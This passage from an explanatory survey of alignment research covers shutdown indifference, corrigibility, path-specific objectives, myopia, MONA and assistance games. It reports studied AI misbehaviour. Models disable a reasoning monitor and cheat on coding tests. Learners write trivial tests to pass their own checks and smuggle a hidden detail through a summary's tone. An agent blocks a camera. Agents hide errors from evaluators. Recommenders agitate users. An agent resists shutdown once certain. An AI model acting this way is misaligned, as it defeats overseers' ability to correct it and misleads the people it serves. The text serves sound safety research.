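The robot can still influence which goal it receives, so its learning process may remain riggable. But it is now indifferent between the goals, so a small gain can decide what it does. It would ask a leading question if doing so saved it a step on the way to the rocks. It would also smash every diamond in the area to get one more rock. Its expected reward from diamonds would fall to zero, but the compensatory reward would make up the loss, and it would expect 11 points. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires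 the agent to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

An indifferent agent has no motive to maintain the mechanism that updates its goals. It may take a shutdown button apart for raw materials, or build helpers that have no shutdown button. It also has no reason to make sure that the signal reflects what people meant. Armstrong therefore thought that designers would need to combine indifference with more active measures.

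It also matters when the reward for shutting down is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which this reward equals what the system expects to earn once it has reached the shutdown button. If the system expects 5 points from there but 7 from a route that avoids the button, it will take the other route. Setting the reward to what it would expect if it avoided shutdown would remove that incentive.

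Armstrong and O'Rourke found another weakness. An agent could delete the compensatory reward without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which should make the compensatory reward more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour the same.

The agent also has to estimate what it would earn if the device blocked the signal, although this almost never happens. Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), objected that reasoning from very unlikely events can produce strange beliefs. An agent that supposes the device has failed might conclude that somebody sabotaged the device, or that its whole model of the world is wrong. The designer can avoid this by making failure more likely, but then some real instructions won't get through.

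In *Corrigibility*, Soares et al. (2015) proposed that an agent with a good shutdown design should shut down when people press the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any systems it creates. They found no proposal that had been shown to do all of this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later proved that a related design is corrigible in a broad range of model worlds that meet certain conditions, including one about preserving the agent's reward function. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a designer can always make an agent indifferent to something, if necessary by deleting all its goals, but the hard part is keeping the agent useful.

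### Correcting an agent that is already running

Almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so Armstrong and colleagues concede that designers must settle a great deal in advance to make one unriggable. This is a large concession, because learning during operation was meant to help with cases that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a designer watches her agent for a week and then rewrites its reward function. What she writes depends on what she saw, which depends on the agent's policy. If her version is final, different policies will generally lead to different reward functions, and the process is riggable. She could instead have the agent treat her version as evidence about a correct reward function that was fixed beforehand. The process can then be uninfluenceable, but the agent may decide that her version is poor evidence and keep behaving as it did before.

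Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change its method of learning. If the method causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop her.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a more recent proposal, gives the agent a way to refuse updates without any loss to its goal, so it doesn't need to prevent them in ways that would involve a loss. Each action then earns the reward expected under the original goal if the agent refused the update, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. The agent therefore acts as it otherwise would have, but accepts the update.

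Hudson tried this on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions gave passing as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still cheated in about 90% of cases. This is encouraging evidence about accepting correction, but the goal was only described in a prompt. Hudson expects training to instil it more robustly.

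The transformation removes a motive for interfering with updates, but the updates people send can still depend on what the agent does. Designers also have to specify beforehand which channels count. Because the agent values each action as if its present goal will last, it would smash the diamonds to get one more rock, as the indifferent robot would.

Armstrong and his co-authors hoped for a compromise process that was "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. There is no known later definition of the phrase. An obvious one would require that the probability of any reward function differ by no more than, say, 0.01 between any two policies. For the child, with banking worth 10 points and medicine 1, this would limit the gain from rigging to 0.09 points. But if banking were worth 10,000 points, the limit would rise to about 100.

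The limit would also have to hold after the agent learns more. If the child found its mother's diary, as in *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, it might then be able to shift the probabilities by 0.4. The chess agent would satisfy even a limit of zero.

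## Changing the objective so that steering does not pay

A designer can also leave the person open to influence but remove what the agent gains by influencing her. This can help even if the agent isn't learning its reward function, as with the recommender that maximises clicks. In the two-post example, the recommender shows the political post because agitating the user gets it more clicks. If it got no reward from agitating her, it would show her the apolitical post.

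### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The designers first train a separate model of the user's preferences. The recommender's reward for choosing a post is then this model's prediction of how likely she is to click on it. In the causal diagram, no path now leads from the decision through her influenced opinion to the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive on her opinion. It still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it looks for posts she would like.

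The model must predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommender influenced her. Suppose the designers train it on the website's ordinary records, where political posts get 0.6 clicks and apolitical posts 0.4. The model will learn those two numbers, which include the benefit of agitating people, so the recommender will go on showing the political post even though the diagram looks safe.

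Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it individually. That removes the influence of posts the user read earlier. The method doesn't help in the two-post example, because the post that agitates the user is also the one she clicks on. The designers would need to know the click rate for a political post among calm people, which is 0.3 in the example, but their records contain no such cases.

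### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it (*subtle*) and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm (*manipulable*). A person's political beliefs may be delicate. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should promote, and a recommender that tried to change them could do a lot of damage.

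A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no ethical ranking, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. If the state is the machinery that delivers the reward, an agent that alters the machinery can also escape the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid some rewards, such as one for moving a market price. Designers may also leave something out of the reward on purpose, as when people ask a judge to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

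Let $Z$ be the delicate state and $Z_a$ the value it takes if the agent chooses action $a$. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)],$$

where $U$ is its total utility. With a *path-specific objective*, it instead chooses the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})],$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The calculation includes all the other effects of $a$, but it gives the delicate state the value that it would have had after the default. In the diagram, this removes every path from the action to the delicate state, so the agent has no control incentive on it. Arrows out of the delicate state remain, because a user's opinions still affect what she clicks on.

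In the two-post example, let the delicate state be the user's mood and let the default leave her calm:

| | Ordinary score | Score if her mood counts as calm |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The apolitical post now scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. The website gets 0.4 clicks instead of 0.6, so it loses the 0.2 clicks that agitation would have added.

The agent can still respond to the user's mood, but it has no reason to change it. Suppose she arrives agitated after watching a televised debate, and the designers use her mood on arrival as the reference value. The political post then scores 0.6 and the apolitical post 0.5, so the agent shows her the political one.

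### Choosing the reference value

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the reference value. The most principled is a *policy baseline*, in which the designer simulates how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. If she can't do that, she can use a *state baseline*, a rule for how the state usually changes. The simplest option is a *fixed state*, such as the user's opinions at sign-up. This needs only a record of those opinions, but it becomes less realistic the more they would have changed anyway.

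In all three cases, the reference value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. Otherwise the agent could gain by changing it. The designer must also choose a sensible default. For example, if the default is to show the political post, the reference mood is agitated, and the political post wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

Some earlier repairs are special cases. Counterfactual learning is a policy baseline with the reward function as the delicate state. If the designers train a model of the user's preferences once and then freeze it, that model is a fixed state.

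The method is hard to apply outside a simulation. When an agent acts over several steps, the designer generally can't determine from experiments alone how much of an effect passes through the delicate state, so she has to add assumptions. She also has to draw a causal diagram and at least partly observe the delicate state, which is difficult if that state is somebody's beliefs. And she has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a complicated ethical choice.

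### Influence without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points in itself, and then take the short path.

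An ordinary agent does this and scores 10. A path-specific objective fixes the person's position as "on the path", so the agent calculates that the short path is blocked whatever it does, goes the long way and scores 1. In this example, a designer could get the same result by deducting 11 points for barging, which would make the ordinary agent's plan worth −1. The path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

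If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so occasionally pushes the person in by accident. It then goes to get the ice cream. They say designers will often want an agent to adapt like this. But while the agent has no reason to push the person in, it also has no reason to pull them out. Similarly, a recommender with this objective wouldn't try to calm a user it had upset.

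The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions.

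Other states may not be stable. In the earlier variant where a calm user clicks on the political post with probability 0.45, that post scores highest even if the calculation treats her as calm, so the recommender agitates every user it serves. Her agitation adds nothing to its score, but she is just as agitated as before. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar worry about people whose favourite content also happens to radicalise them. A designer can show that a state is unstable by finding one harmful example, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

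Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The service has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever the service shows them. Twenty recommenders learn in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, and ranked the recommenders as if those interests had stayed at a reference value.

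In 100 runs of each set-up, interests drifted more slowly with all three kinds of reference value, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. But interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that people come to like what they see. Accurate recommenders caused more, since they kept showing people the same topics. The experiment is good evidence that the method removes one cause of drift. It can't show how much drift would remain among real readers, because the researchers chose how easily the simulated readers' interests change.

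### How far ahead the agent looks

A simpler approach is to shorten the agent's *horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. If changing somebody's tastes increases reward only next week, an agent that counts only today's reward has no reason to do it. Researchers call an agent with a very short horizon *myopic*.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, separate three effects of the horizon to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. This kind of incentive is broader than a control incentive because it also includes side effects.

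A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's mind about a subject, an agent that plans only five conversations ahead can't learn to plan this.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. It loses 100 points the first time, because he doesn't want to see them, but gains 100 points each time after that. The system comes out ahead only if it counts the points from at least three steps.

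They prove a more general version of this. Suppose a person can have only two reward functions, an original one and an influenced one, and that the system can move them to the influenced one by taking a certain action. Every action has a predictable effect, and the person can never change back. Let $\bar r_{\text{infl}}$ be the average reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after influencing the person, as judged by the influenced reward function. Let $\bar r_{\text{orig}}$ be the best long-run average without influencing them, as judged by the original one. If

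$$\bar r_{\text{infl}} - \bar r_{\text{orig}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then a system that maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment has an incentive to influence them, provided its horizon is long enough.

This is because influencing the person loses a limited number of points, while the benefit keeps accumulating. If the system loses 100 points at first and then gains half a point per step, it breaks even after 200 steps. The main condition is easy to meet, because the influenced person only has to be slightly easier to satisfy. The assumption that nobody ever changes back is less realistic. If people gradually recovered their old preferences, the system would have to keep influencing them, and the repeated losses might outweigh the benefit however long the horizon.

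However, a longer horizon can also reveal that influence does harm later. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Here is a version with made-up numbers:

| | User who trusts the site | Disillusioned user |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 3 | 1 |
| Honest headline | 2 | 0 |

Clickbait makes the user disillusioned at the next step, and an honest headline makes her trust the site. A system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, because it earns 1 point more than an honest headline whether she is trusting or disillusioned. If she starts out trusting, the system gets 3 points once and then 1 point per step. Over two steps, an honest headline followed by clickbait would earn 5 points, while clickbait twice would earn 4, so a system that looks two steps ahead starts with an honest headline.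 If it replans at every step, it will keep showing honest headlines and earn 2 points each time. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. In the two-post example, a short horizon doesn't help because the user becomes agitated and clicks within a single step. In a later comparison of eight possible objectives, they add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is really myopic.

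### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already found that a system may optimize for results further in the future than its designers intended. In their terms, an incentive to change users is present if changing them would improve the system's performance, and it is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn to pursue it even with plenty of training. A myopic recommender might improve next month's figures by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, but it won't learn to do so if its training never links its actions to those figures. The danger is that changing the training method may reveal the incentive, even if what counts as good performance stays the same.

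Krueger and colleagues designed a "unit test" to check for this, named after the small tests that programmers run on separate pieces of code. An agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
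| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it reduces the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers train the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to get more later. A recommender would do the same if it gave up some clicks today to make a user more predictable tomorrow.

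In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. A learner fails to the extent that it makes worse predictions now to have an easier task later.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their settings. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still maximising only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better over time, so the outer loop kept copying them. A company that tries ten myopic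 recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks would be selecting in a similar way.

Failures occurred even when the outer loop looked at only one round at a time. According to the researchers, this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is therefore collecting the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. When they trained a Q-learning agent to care only about its current reward, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It had mostly defected in rounds that followed defection, earning −1/2, and cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, earning 0. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although it was worse in any single round.

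Their remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the learner that made the change. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, but the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten learners and replacement happened after every round.

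Context swapping didn't work well in the simulated news service. Population-based training had made recommendations there more accurate, but it had also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. This suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the opportunity to steer users. When the experiment was later repeated, context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Eventually it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further than before. Farquhar and colleagues, who ran the later experiment, point out that the copies of the environment become less alike over time, and that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already changed.

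### Myopia with an overseer's foresight

A myopic agent is also bad at useful things that take several steps, such as writing tests for a program before writing the program. *MONA* tries to get around this by having an overseer do the looking ahead. In state $s$, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action $a$ with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest

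$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer approves of an action if they expect it to be useful later, without waiting to see what happens.

A MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, as the paper proves with the path criterion. For an ordinary learner, a path runs from each action through the states that follow to every later reward. For a MONA agent, later rewards don't count towards the current decision, so those paths don't lead to its utility.

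In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for passing the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones. These results were consistent over ten training runs of each method. In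 effect, the ordinary learner was steering its feedback, since it wrote the tests used to score its code.

In another task, the model had to summarise a document, leaving out a certain personal detail, and then make a decision from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to convey the detail through the tone of the summary, but MONA did not.

The researchers designed these tasks to make such cheating likely, so the results are little evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. In another test, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude, but it produced the same behaviour as MONA, so the comparison was inconclusive.

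MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In one variant of the summary task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy, and the cheating returned. A developer could make the same mistake by approving a chatbot's replies according to how satisfied the user is a week later. The chatbot would then have a reason to make the user easier to satisfy.

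MONA also does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user for an immediate good rating. In the two-post example, the political post would still earn 0.2 more clicks, so the overseer would have to favour the apolitical post by more than 0.2 for the agent to choose it. They could do this only if they realised that the political post would agitate people.

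A myopic agent can also stumble on a longer scheme if the first step happens to earn a good reward. The researchers therefore claim only that a MONA agent has less reason to look for such schemes, not that it will avoid them.

### What it costs and what happened next

A MONA agent can miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. In 2025, the researchers intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

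The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would expect to earn from that point on. The agent then chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert on average.

The researchers studied this trade-off in a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. They want the agent to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The agent blocked the camera more often when it had a longer horizon. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. A designer with a poor overseer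 may therefore have to accept a longer horizon, and so a greater risk of cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens in this grid when the overseer has to be learned from data. In the original researchers' released results, the ordinary learner blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Its approval came from a perfect overseer calculated from the ideal policy. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple statistical models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

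The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most set-ups only once. It may not have learned enough to do either task, since blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one. Longer training could make it more useful or teach it to cheat, and Heath's experiments don't show which.

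## Making the agent uncertain about what the person wants

A MONA agent depends on an overseer who can recognise a good action. Another approach scores the agent by what the person wants, even if she never says it, and the agent has to find out what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Most researchers now call it an *assistance game*.

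In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants. She knows $\theta$ and the assistant doesn't. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the score that both players try to maximise as

$$E\big(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, x_t, y_t; \theta),$$

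where $E$ stands for the expected value, $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The same $\theta$ appears in every term, and no action changes it. The assistant can learn about $\theta$ only from what the person does, so it treats her behaviour as evidence.

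### Why a forged answer gains nothing

Suppose again that an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Its programmer knows which is right, but the agent starts out thinking each is equally likely.

| What the agent does | Reward if cake is right | Reward if death is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then follows the honest answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Forces the programmer to say "death", then causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
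| Forces the programmer to say "cake", then bakes one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Forcing an answer changes what the programmer says but not what is right, so the agent does best by asking. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" also has no reason to avoid the question, because it already believes cake is right and so bakes one.

Rohin Shah made the general argument in a discussion of Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* An assistance game has one true reward function by construction, so the best policy must obey conservation of expected evidence about it, which a policy that rigs the learning violates. Shah again attributes rigging to training that improves the agent's actions but not its rule for updating. In an assistance game, the agent maximises the reward it expects under its prior, and misreading the evidence lowers that expected reward. Its learning process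 is uninfluenceable because $\theta$ is a fact about the environment.

Shah doesn't claim that such an agent will learn the right thing. If it has a poor model of people, it might give a man heroin to find out whether he likes it, see him ask for more, and conclude that he does. But Shah says it would not give him heroin in order to make itself learn an easy goal.

### Playing the game at scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct block change earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

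With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build little or nothing, because early guesses about an unknown house are usually wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan. This assistant reduced a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed about 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the player alone. Real players also needed fewer actions with it and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

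This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but weak evidence about steering, because nothing the assistant did could change the plan. The simulator also had access to the plan, so it could calculate the true reward during training, whereas nobody can look up $\theta$ for a real person's wishes.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the agent's score depends on the true reward rather than on feedback. They also say that an accurate model of human behaviour is essential.

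### Shah and Armstrong on what counts as learning

Armstrong replied that a prior over reward functions is of little use without a *bridging law*, a rule for inferring what people want from what they do. His example is an agent that gives cake and death a 50-50 prior and updates on what the programmers say. This description could fit two quite different agents, although it sounds like learning about a fact.

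Let $a$ be whatever the agent did before it heard the answer "death". With even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{``death''}, a) = \frac{P(\text{``death''} \mid \text{death}, a)}{P(\text{``death''} \mid \text{death}, a) + P(\text{``death''} \mid \text{cake}, a)}.$$

If the agent asked honestly, this is $1/(1+0) = 1$. If it forced the answer, the programmers would have said "death" in either case, so the result is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ and the agent has learned nothing. Now suppose the update rule leaves out $a$ and makes the agent certain whenever it hears "death". Forcing the answer is then worth 3 points and asking is worth 2. The agent's prior and the words it hears are unchanged, but its belief now depends on an answer it can control.

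Shah and Armstrong agree that an agent can't rig its learning if the prior and the update concern something truly beyond its influence. Armstrong's further point is that an agent can behave just as badly without rigging anything. Let $I_{cake}$ be 1 if the programmers say "cake" and 0 otherwise, and define $I_{death}$ in the same way. Then

$$R = I_{cake} R_{cake} + I_{death} R_{death}$$

is a single, fixed reward function. An agent that believes this is what people want will force them to say "death", and it will have learned nothing false by doing so.

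People have real goals with the same structure as that function, even though it looks silly. A patient may want an operation if she consents to it and no operation if she doesn't. An agent that expects the operation to go well then has a reason to talk her into consenting.

Armstrong's heroin example shows how an agent could arrive at such a function by itself. The agent correctly predicts that a man would refuse heroin if asked first, but would ask for more if somebody forced him to take it. It also assumes that he always knows what he wants. The reward function that fits both the prediction and the assumption is one where he wants no heroin if asked first and wants heroin if forced. If the wish for heroin is easier to satisfy, the agent's best policy is to force it on him without asking.

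Shah answered that he meant only rigging relative to a given prior. He agreed that it would probably be unsafe to update on every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational, and that assistance games are far from handling people who learn new preferences. Shah seems right about rigging, but that doesn't help the man in the example. Besides checking whether $\theta$ is fixed, a designer has to check which reward functions the agent considers and how it connects them to behaviour.

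### A wrong model of the person

The post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes a similar critique. It objects to two assumptions: that people know their own values, and that they either act rationally or make mistakes in one specific way. The usual model of mistakes is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. Here $u$ is the option's value to her, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best one.

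Even a perfectly rational person can be unable to correct an assistant that misunderstands why she acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a robot that helps somebody build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order. The robot assumes that the person builds as if she were alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. If she wants A, she will certainly place a block at the side. If she wants B, she will do so half the time. So if the robot starts with probability $b$ for A and sees her place a block at the side, its new probability is

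$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.25, this rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If she instead places her block on top, the robot is certain she wants B. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, no move gets her shape A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that she chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would make that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning shows what the person wants in one step.

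People may also still be finding out what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person repeatedly suggests one of several options, the robot chooses one, and the person sees how good it was. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option, apart from occasional slips, could leave her worse off than having no robot.

An assistant could try to learn people's biases along with their goals, as the one in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) does. But it's often impossible to tell biases from goals by behaviour alone. The man who asks for more heroin may want it or may be addicted. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described adding information by learning how people plan in tasks where their reward function is known, then using that to infer their goals in other tasks. This works only if people plan the same way in both kinds of task.

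### What the person can't see

An assistant with exactly the right goal may still have a reason to hide information from the person it helps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with a person's observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but tell her more about the world.

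In one of their examples, a user is choosing a version of a program from a list. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software but can't tell her, so it removes the others from the list. Each removal hides something from her, but if she knows how the assistant chooses what to remove, she can infer from the shortened list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged from the assistant's whole policy, which the user knows, rather than from each action. If the assistant can send the user messages without a penalty, it doesn't need to remove anything.

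In another, more troubling example, an assistant wants to know whether a user prefers computers built for graphics processing to ordinary ones, but the only two available are ordinary. It makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The assistant learns her real preference by deceiving her, so a fixed goal doesn't make an agent honest, even though it removes the benefit of distorting what the agent learns. Here too, the incentive to deceive her disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

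An assistant may also withhold information because it expects people to make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so that setting looks worth 4 points on average. For a Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$, the expected rewards are

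$$\text{summary: } 4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\left(\frac{e}{e+1} + 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right) \approx 3.86.$$

The assistant shows her the summary. The result depends on a model in which people become careless when little is at stake.

Standard training on human feedback has a more serious problem with hidden information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases where evaluators see only part of what a system did, but the training treats their judgements as if they had seen everything. The system then learns to maximise the reward that evaluators believe it earned. In the paper's example, an agent installing software can hide its error messages. An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. If she is not suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide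 its failures.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Evaluators overestimate the agent more than they would overestimate a truly optimal one, so it gets better feedback. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They prove that if the state of the world fully determines what evaluators see, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

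An assistance game can reverse the incentive to hide errors. Emmons and colleagues imagine a software installation that succeeds half the time, after which the user may run an experiment. The experiment earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she would lose half a point on average by running it, so she doesn't. With a log, she runs it only after a success, and she and the assistant earn half a point on average. The assistant therefore turns on the log, which also shows any errors.

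But to learn the right goal from feedback, a system would also need to know what the evaluators saw and how they interpreted it, and even that may not be enough. In Lang and colleagues' example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the system can't learn from the feedback how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. In four small tests, a learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three and kept hiding errors in the fourth. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

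### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Russell and his colleagues also expect uncertainty to make an agent accept correction. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the person wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the agent is 60% sure that she does. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Announcing the plan and letting her switch the agent off is worth 6 on average, because she will switch it off only if she doesn't want the plan. The agent therefore leaves the decision to her.

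The agent's reason to leave the decision to her weakens as it learns. Suppose it also thinks she decides wrongly one time in ten. If it thinks the plan is good with probability $p$, then leaving the decision to her is worth $9p - (1-p)$, or $10p - 1$, and going ahead is worth $20p - 10$. Once $p$ is above 0.9, the agent does better by overriding her.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that an agent can foresee a point when it will have learned all it can, so it does better to resist being switched off now, gather the remaining evidence and act on it. If its final view of what people want is wrong, they can't correct it. In the post's example, an agent believes that people want paperclips and is unsure only about the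 colour. Once they tell it their favourite colour, it has no further use for them.

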